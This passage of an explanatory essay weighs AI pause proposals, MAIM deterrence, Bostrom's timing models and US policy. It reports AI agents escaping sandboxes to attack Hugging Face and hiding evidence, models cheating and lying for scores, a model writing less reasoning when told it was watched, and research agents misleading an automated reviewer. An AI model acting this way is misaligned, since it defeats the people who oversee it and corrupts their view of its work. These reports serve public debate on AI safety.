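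They would likewise protect AI companies' secrets from terrorists, but would not try to make them secure against a superpower. Doing so would take years, drive away foreign researchers (at most US AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals) and alarm rivals who could no longer see what the companies were doing. Deliberately leaving a strategic industry open to Chinese espionage would be a strange policy for an American president to defend. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging either, because the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty thirty years later.

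Companies would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would keep advanced chips from terrorists and unstable regimes, which may not respond to threats as a great power would. States would also need to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to admit inspectors. They suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether the owner was complying. Eventually, states might build joint off-switches.

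MAIM's proponents don't want the stand-off to last for decades, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as a path to enforceable agreements. They argue that rivals would accept a halt only if each could detect and stop cheating. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead rivals to negotiate, whereas MIRI would write the agreement first and threaten force to protect it.

### Would China attack, and would America give way?

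In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS breaks the forecast into three claims and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States leads and China has to respond, though he says the same logic would work with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
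| If so, China will attack US AI projects and delay them by at least six months | About 60% | China could not trust promises that America would respect its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China | Washington may think China is bluffing, or its hawks may prevail |

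Treating the claims as largely independent, Delaney multiplies the estimates:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

He therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that MAIM would stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The result is sensitive to small disagreements, since someone who put each claim at 80% would get 51%, and someone who put each at 50% would get 12.5%. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not to be true and still expect the whole argument to fail.

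The second claim is defined to cover only delays from actual attacks. It would therefore be false if China's threats alone persuaded Washington not to race, even though deterrence would have worked. Delaney's conclusion allows for threats as well as actions, so the calculation probably understates the chance of a peaceful stand-off.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before Delaney published this version, but they answered an earlier critique by Delaney and Peter Wildeford. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn those months into a huge gap. They added that a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies planning for automated research are wrong.

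Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act, as did David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. This is convincing about the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but it is much weaker evidence that a president or a party leader would risk a war because of an analyst's forecast. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could watch the American projects closely and still fail to recognize which developments mattered.

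### Progress without a clear threshold

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks the forecast is wrong about how technology changes. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant scientific idea takes time to test and put into production. If he is right, no single moment will give one country absolute power, so no other country has to start a war to prevent it.

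This contradicts step 1 most directly. A gradual race might give America better drones one year and better cyberweapons the next, while China caught up or led elsewhere. Each advantage would be unwelcome to the country that lacked it, but states have lived with such gaps before. Mazarr admits that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that leaders who expected a sudden shift might act on that belief. He sees little sign so far that leaders expect one. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

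Abecassis raises the opposite problem, that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond once they noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to intervene. They add that states could set an earlier limit if the time turned out to be shorter. Delaney also thinks MAIM works best in this middle range, because China may find out too late if progress is too fast, and the United States may never get a decisive lead if it is too slow.

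MAIM therefore depends on a forecast that nobody can check yet. It needs an explosive speed-up from AI to last between several months and a few years, but researchers disagree about whether one will happen at all, let alone how long it would take. The strategy could fail even if its other assumptions are correct.

Critics also say the red lines are too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be a useless red line. They propose drawing it instead at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help, and argue that sabotage would then be clearly justified. Delaney thinks even this line is blurred, because a country could expand its training runs and automate its research in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke an attack.

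The twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic illustrates his point. People still direct the work there, so it is not recursion in the strict sense. Yet nobody has said whether China should start to worry when the speed-up reaches threefold, or tenfold, or when no person approves the experiments any more. An outside power would also have trouble knowing that any of these had happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals have avoided crossing that line without knowing exactly where it is. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence behaviour. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know precisely when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, but is probably more careful because NATO might.

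Vagueness does less harm in these examples than it would in AI. Everyone would notice if an attack shut down a national power grid, and radar can show an aircraft crossing a border, but much of AI research happens out of sight. Courts can settle disputes over what is "reasonable", but no court could settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing in time. Vagueness can still make a government cautious, but it also makes it easier for one government to think it is safely below the line while the other is preparing to attack.

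### Would anyone believe the threat?

Mazarr doesn't believe the threat, because he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or would have good enough intelligence to justify a war. This objection is strongest against kinetic strikes. A threat of covert or digital sabotage is easier to believe, because states already carry out cyberattacks on each other without starting wars. But if a determined rival could repair the damage and continue, that threat might be too weak to deter it, and any attack powerful enough to stop it might be too dangerous to carry out. It is also hard to estimate how long an attack would delay a project.

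The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his co-authors point to another weakness. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is also what it would lose if it were sabotaged. Suppose sabotage would stop the project with probability s, success would bring a gain G, and an attack would impose an extra loss L beyond the loss of the project itself. Racing then pays if

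(1 − s) × G > s × L

Suppose a state gains G if its AI project succeeds and loses L if the project is sabotaged. If L is zero, racing is worthwhile as long as there is any chance of success. Even if sabotage would work 90% of the time, the threat deters the state only when L is more than a ninth of G. If the prize is lasting dominance over the world, the loss from sabotage would have to be enormous to deter the state.

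Hendrycks and Khoja in effect reply that L is larger and G smaller than this suggests. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It would also confirm its rivals' worst suspicions and give them a reason to escalate. Because the threat applies above all to the riskiest methods, it could push a state towards safer ones even if it never persuaded that state to stop. A leader who thought that superintelligence would probably escape control might not see success as a gain at all, but such a leader would have good reason to hold back even without a threat.

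The most worrying objection is that the threat would frighten both sides too much. Mazarr, Rehman and a third RAND colleague warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watched the other with growing paranoia and misread what it saw. Mazarr adds that a country which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might then be able to block the attack, so each side has a reason to finish quickly and to strike before the other finishes. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM works only if attacking first succeeds.

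Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but they don't think this counts against their proposal. They compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. They say the danger of a premature attack comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They even suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. In their view, clear escalation ladders and inspections would at least lower the risk.

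They are right that the fear exists whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. But governments that follow their advice would also develop better ways to attack each other's projects, possibly years before they agreed on inspections. A country can prepare an attack alone and in secret, but it needs its rival's cooperation to agree on warnings and limits. The means of attack are therefore likely to come before the agreements meant to reassure both sides.

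Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep a close watch on the other, invest enough not to fall far behind, and make its AI industry and critical infrastructure hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

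These proposals conflict with MAIM on whether states should fortify their AI projects. Mazarr thinks fortification would calm a country that feared a surprise attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. China's reaction would probably depend on whether it already believed the Americans were making such a bid, and a promise not to attack would not stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan also would not slow AI down, so it is a poor substitute for MAIM for anyone who thinks the main danger is loss of control.

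Delaney concludes that the choice depends on how a person weighs the risk of misaligned AI against the risk of nuclear war. Someone who thinks alignment is almost impossible without a long delay could accept a risk of war to force one, while someone who expects MAIM to lead to nuclear war and thinks alignment is manageable should prefer almost anything else. He also identifies measures that make sense on either view, including research on alignment and on ways to verify an agreement.

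### What Jacob Stokes proposed

Newspapers and websites took up a one-sided version of this idea in September 2026. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed the demand in its title to Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes, now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, actually recommends something milder.

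Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 27 August 2026) assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists. None of its nine recommendations calls for a strike. One is a "scenario exercise" in which Washington would work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The paper also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first, track China's progress, and put AGI on the agenda of diplomatic talks with Beijing.

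Stokes mentions bombing in a discussion of options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as writing that "the final option" would be kinetic attack, "the most dangerous" option, which would "carry the most escalation risk". It also reports him as saying that conventional munitions can destroy data centres.

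These sentences are not in the executive summary or the recommendations. They probably come from the report's discussion of what might happen when one country has AGI and the other doesn't, because all three press accounts treat them as part of the report and "laggard state" fits that discussion. If so, Stokes wrote that bombing was possible and listed it as the last and most dangerous option, and TechRadar's headline wrongly presented it as advice.

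Stokes's public remarks were closer to a call for preparation. According to Azernews, he said at an online event a week after the report came out that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI and begin working out what intelligence would justify doing so. That means planning for possible strikes, including preventive ones, which is serious even without exaggeration. Governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid, but having a plan also makes an option easier to choose in a crisis.

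Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues expect every great power to threaten the others, and American projects would be the most likely first target because the United States is ahead. Stokes instead considers how America might stop China, and he also recommends that America keep investing in AI. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM, it might be, if the United States were making a bid for dominance.

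Parts of Stokes's own report weaken the case for an attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. He also doubts that AGI is the overriding goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley. And he warns that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, leaving a president with no obvious moment to act. If all this is right, the United States would be risking war with a nuclear power to prevent an advantage it might be able to tolerate.

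Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea of strikes a dangerous delusion and said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It was particularly worried that extreme ideas could move into official policy from CNAS, the think tank that Kurt Campbell helped to found before he coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It also treated Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had set out to influence policy. He had been comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose science officials had to learn before deciding what to do about them.

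The newspaper's larger complaint was that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat. It called for open international cooperation and said China would not let the "fantasy" succeed, but it made no threat against American data centres. Nobody can tell from an article in a state newspaper what China's armed forces are planning. Still, MAIM requires each side to understand that the other might sabotage a bid for dominance and to see this as part of a mutual stand-off, whereas Global Times saw only American aggression.

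## The case for carrying on

Anyone who wants to slow, ban or sabotage frontier AI has to believe that the danger justifies the drawbacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, thinks an AI takeover is science fiction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the danger seriously but points out that people die waiting for cures AI might bring, and that a state strong enough to enforce a halt could itself be dangerous. Donald Trump worries that the United States would lose its lead to China.

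Some of these positions conflict. If LeCun is right that today's AI is nowhere near superintelligence, a halt now would not deprive anyone of medical advances from superintelligence or let China gain a decisive weapon.

### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that the attack on Hugging Face doesn't worry him either. He told her that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

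LeCun is right that OpenAI's test environment was faulty. But METR's investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment, so they weren't doing exactly what they had been asked to do. Blaming the sandbox isn't reassuring either, because the agents also got past OpenAI's repairs. Someone who accepts LeCun's diagnosis could still conclude that companies shouldn't train stronger agents until they can build a secure sandbox.

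In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks robots will need a completely new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts the next action. He also ruled out the sudden appearance of an AI that could dominate people, because progress comes gradually and in many fields.

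Mathematics and software are awkward exceptions. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 445* in February that AI systems had solved frontier mathematical proofs. AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments, so a system that excelled at those could help build a better one while knowing very little about the physical world. The twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic counts against LeCun's confidence that progress will stay gradual, but it doesn't refute him, because nobody has shown that faster work on language models leads to superintelligence.

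His scepticism also weakens the case for some proposals more than others. If nobody can build superintelligence with present methods, a ban on superintelligence alone would do no harm for now, but MIRI's cap on training runs would still do a great deal of harm, because it would stop companies from building ordinary, useful models.

LeCun added that AI development is safer than building a jet, provided there are proper safety standards. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause so that someone could write such standards. On this point, they and LeCun disagree mainly about whether the standards should come before or after the next model.

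Some philosophers dispute the argument that AI is dangerous. Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable systems would seek power whatever their final aims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments for existential risk from AI. It adds that if the threat is less likely than people think, problems such as poverty and climate change deserve more of their attention.

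Others find the idea of superintelligence too vague to worry about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a sceptic, Fearon, who asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that is assumed to be beyond what people can yet conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. So a danger can be real before anyone understands it, though people have also feared many things that turned out not to exist. Vagueness is a more serious problem for a law, as the changing definition in the Sanders and Casar bill shows.

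Some pause advocates would stop AI development for a 10% risk, so LeCun can't answer them just by pointing out that researchers' estimates are guesses. He would have to show that the true risk is far lower.

### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could be dangerous. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

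About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would immediately end all those deaths, unless it killed everyone. In a one-year delay, 0.75% of the people now living would die, but researchers would have another year to make the AI safer. Counting only people now living, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points.

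The exact condition is slightly easier to meet:

p₀ − p₁ > d × (1 − p₁)

Here p₀ is the chance that AI kills everyone if developers launch it now, p₁ is the chance if they launch it a year later, and d is the share of people who die during that year, 0.75%. The last factor reflects that people who die waiting lose only a chance of rescue, since the AI might have killed them anyway.

If the risk starts at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the work done in that year brings it below about 9.3%, a relative reduction of about 7%. If the risk starts at 1%, the work has to bring it down to 0.25%, which is much harder. If it starts below 0.75%, no delay can be worthwhile on these terms. So people who disagree about the size of the risk can reach opposite conclusions about a pause even if they agree about how fast safety research is going.

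The threshold also depends heavily on what a successful AI would do and on what counts as a loss:

| If AI succeeds | Fall in the risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| All deaths stop at once | 0.75 points |
| One death in ten stops, and never more | 0.075 points |
| One death in ten stops in the first year, two in the second, and all by the tenth | About 0.75 points |
| Everyone lives ten years longer; life-years count instead of lives | About 0.15 points |
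| Everyone lives about 1,400 years; life-years count | About 0.75 points |
| Nobody lives longer, but every year of life is twice as good | About 1.25 points |
| All deaths stop at once; 100 future people count for each living person | About 0.007 points |

The slow arrival of AI's benefits would reduce the harm of a delay less than it seems to. If AI took ten years to end all deaths, preventing another tenth of them each year, a one-year delay would push back the whole schedule. In each of ten years, a tenth of deaths would then go unprevented, adding up to a full year's deaths. The total would be lower only if AI never prevented most deaths, or if ordinary medicine would have caught up in the meantime.

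Counting life-years makes delay less harmful if AI brings only modest medical progress. Someone who dies before getting medicine that would have added ten years to their life loses those ten years, whereas extinction would take about 50 from the average person. But if AI could keep everyone young, the old would have as much to lose as the young, and the threshold returns to 0.75 points. Prosperity can matter even more than medicine, because a delay postpones it for everyone, not only for those who die that year.

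Including future generations changes the answer most, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would only postpone their lives. Bostrom leaves them out of this paper, though he notes that his 2003 work shows that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Even someone who cares mainly about the future has a reason not to delay AI indefinitely, since humanity could destroy itself in another way first. If other catastrophes carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year to lower the total risk. Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against each other in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also thinks selfish people who value their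 own survival should accept even greater risks, which is worrying if they are the ones building AI.

### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If all goes well, everyone would then face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that AI kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average if

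(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, or below 33% if AI added only 20 years. Both figures assume the alternative is never building superintelligence, which is more than most pause advocates want. Bostrom himself notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

His second model is more useful because it includes the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk. The best time to wait is

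t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate afterwards. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%, which gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
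|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Waits are short when safety research goes very well, because it soon removes most of the risk. They are also often short when it goes badly, because waiting barely lowers the risk while people keep dying.

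This result depends heavily on the assumed death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years people have left and treating the rate as constant. Only 0.75% of people die in a year, because most of the world's population is fairly young. Using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. That overcorrects a little, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but with realistic death rates the best pause in the model is still much longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

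The best length of time to wait before launch also depends heavily on people's preferences, so no single estimate is a sound basis for policy. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. It drops back to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, then rises to 4.4 years if, in addition, extra years become less valuable the more of them a person already has.

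Bostrom's most elaborate version is based on his belief that researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. In one scenario, safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. If the system is already available and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the system would normally arrive in five years but planners could speed it up, he finds that they should build it immediately, study it for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pause advocates would dispute that slower progress towards the system adds so little safety.

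They can also use the model to support their own case. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain. With a starting risk of 99%, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of about 16 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and 35 years if it falls by a hundredth. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore disagree far more about how dangerous AI is than about what to do if Yudkowsky is right about the risk.

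Specialised medical AI offers a way out of the dilemma, and Casar and MIRI would both allow it during a halt. Bostrom concedes that if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He also thinks near-AGI systems wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world.

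The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by hurrying than other people do. Although he is 58, Häggström calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*, and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

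Bostrom doesn't claim that his results support any particular policy, partly because he thinks a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Some of the harm he has in mind would come from governments.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause would require "a strong control apparatus" and could push the world towards totalitarianism. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines as chips and training methods improved. If they didn't, he says, a pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it.

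MIRI would also restrict research. A government with the power to decide which computer science is too dangerous to publish could easily use that power for other purposes, such as suppressing work that embarrasses it.

Bostrom expects a ban that exempts national security to move AI work from companies into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and someone could use the AI to stage a coup. Yudkowsky would allow no such exemption. That would avoid this problem, but inspectors would then need access to secret military sites.

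Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. He compares the authorities to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who resolves to go in but keeps waiting a little longer. Rivalry between developers would normally end the waiting, but a single international body with wide discretion could delay indefinitely. If that body was wrong, strict worldwide enforcement would prevent development from continuing anywhere else. If enforcement was loose, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

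Scher and colleagues reply that the present course would concentrate power even more. They can also point out that their rules start with large chip clusters and a few thousand technical staff, which is closer to nuclear inspection than to mass surveillance.

That is a good answer for a pause of a few years, but it gets weaker as the halt gets longer and the controls have to tighten. The people who think alignment could take 30 years also think a halt matters most, so they have the most to explain about state power.

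Bostrom worries less about a voluntary pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends once a rival catches up. He also sees some promise in a deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. Amodei could accept much of this.

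### The Trump administration and China

Trump rejects even a modest slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump said he worried about losing America's edge over China and argued that winning would help to address the risks of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He told reporters on the same trip to Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

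The next day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots weren't going to take over the world. Huang also considers the risks overblown, though a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals. He also accused them of worrying that they would be sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He wrote that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them.

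The companies have paused, though mostly for weeks at a time. *Pacing the Frontier*, which company staff signed, says longer pauses are unlikely because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Sacks's advice works for a company with a comfortable lead, but few companies have one.

Trump claims both that the danger is a hoax and that winning would help to address it. These claims conflict, because winning can't address a danger that doesn't exist. Even if the danger is real, being first helps only a country that can control what it builds, and Yudkowsky thinks no country could. A more careful argument is that the United States could use a long lead to make its systems safe, whereas a close race would force it to skimp on safety. That argument supports a slowdown once the lead is long enough.

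By November Trump was describing the technology in milder terms. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th, he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

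Fear of China is a reasonable objection to Sanders's plan, under which American companies would stop first. Even so, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would threaten the American lead less than many people think. Fear of China is a much weaker objection to a treaty that binds both countries. If Trump rules out all international regulation, he also rules out the agreement that could let America slow down without falling behind. He could still argue that China would cheat without inspectors catching it, but that is a reason to find out whether inspections can work.

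The administration has settled for voluntary controls, which don't limit how fast companies can train their next models. Its officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss the accord the companies had signed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of the year it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls should help stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did in July.

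## Would a pause make AI safer?

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether a pause in training larger models would make AI safer, even if every government agreed to it. Some worry that researchers would learn little during the pause and that development would advance suddenly when it ended. Others think safety research needs time more than anything else.

The case for delay is that developers find it easier to make models more capable than to control them. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on people's ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on the problem in November. In *One of AI's most careful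 thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training produces models that cheat and lie for high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast as they could, though he says any such number is subjective.

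Testing has fallen behind too. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might one day get around this, but researchers can't yet read a model's aims from its weights.

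Setting up institutions would take even longer. Congress would have to create and staff Sanders's Department of Artificial Intelligence before it could review any models, and MIRI expects to need several smaller agreements before a treaty.

Geoffrey Irving adds a reason to accept delay even if it turns out to be unnecessary. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, he says that developers who run a failed capability experiment get a weak model, notice and try again, whereas a serious alignment failure may be irreversible. He isn't very worried about the economic effects of a delay, because people are far from making full use of existing models.

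### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In 2023, Nora Belrose, who studied interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, made the best-known case against a pause. She argued that people make complex systems safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting them. A pause would have restricted researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

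She also argued from history. Before 2020, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they were in effect already in a pause. They produced theory, most of which she considered useless or misleading, and MIRI itself had conceded that its research programme failed. She expected another pause to have similar results, with plausible but false ideas surviving because nobody could test them.

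Part of Belrose's argument has held up, and Amodei now also says that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the faults that matter. But Belrose was too optimistic about those faults. She thought training would almost certainly make a model less likely to plot in secret, because training adjusts every part of the network and plotting does nothing to improve the score. The Hugging Face agents have since shown that hiding evidence can improve the score.

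Her argument also leaves open whether a year of research during a pause would be worth having, since it shows only that such a year is worth less than an ordinary one.

Belrose also worried that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued, in secret or in countries with looser rules. *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”*, from the same debate, replies that a halt by the industry's leaders alone could gain years to arrange a global one. The time gained depends on how far behind the other developers are, and the leaders of 2026 would not gain years if Amodei is right about the size of the American lead.

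### What AI researchers achieved with existing models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, tested how much safety work current models can do. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were set to find ways of training ten known faults out of other models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong). The models to be repaired were small, with roughly two to seven billion weights.

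Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. It could read the other agents' results, but it could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training had achieved:

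share = (new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that achieved 64% of the possible improvement on one test and 4% on another would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall.

The agents improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, the top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

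The comparison was uneven, as the study acknowledges. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Researchers at the frontier companies might also have done better. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

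Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method. None of the reported winning methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

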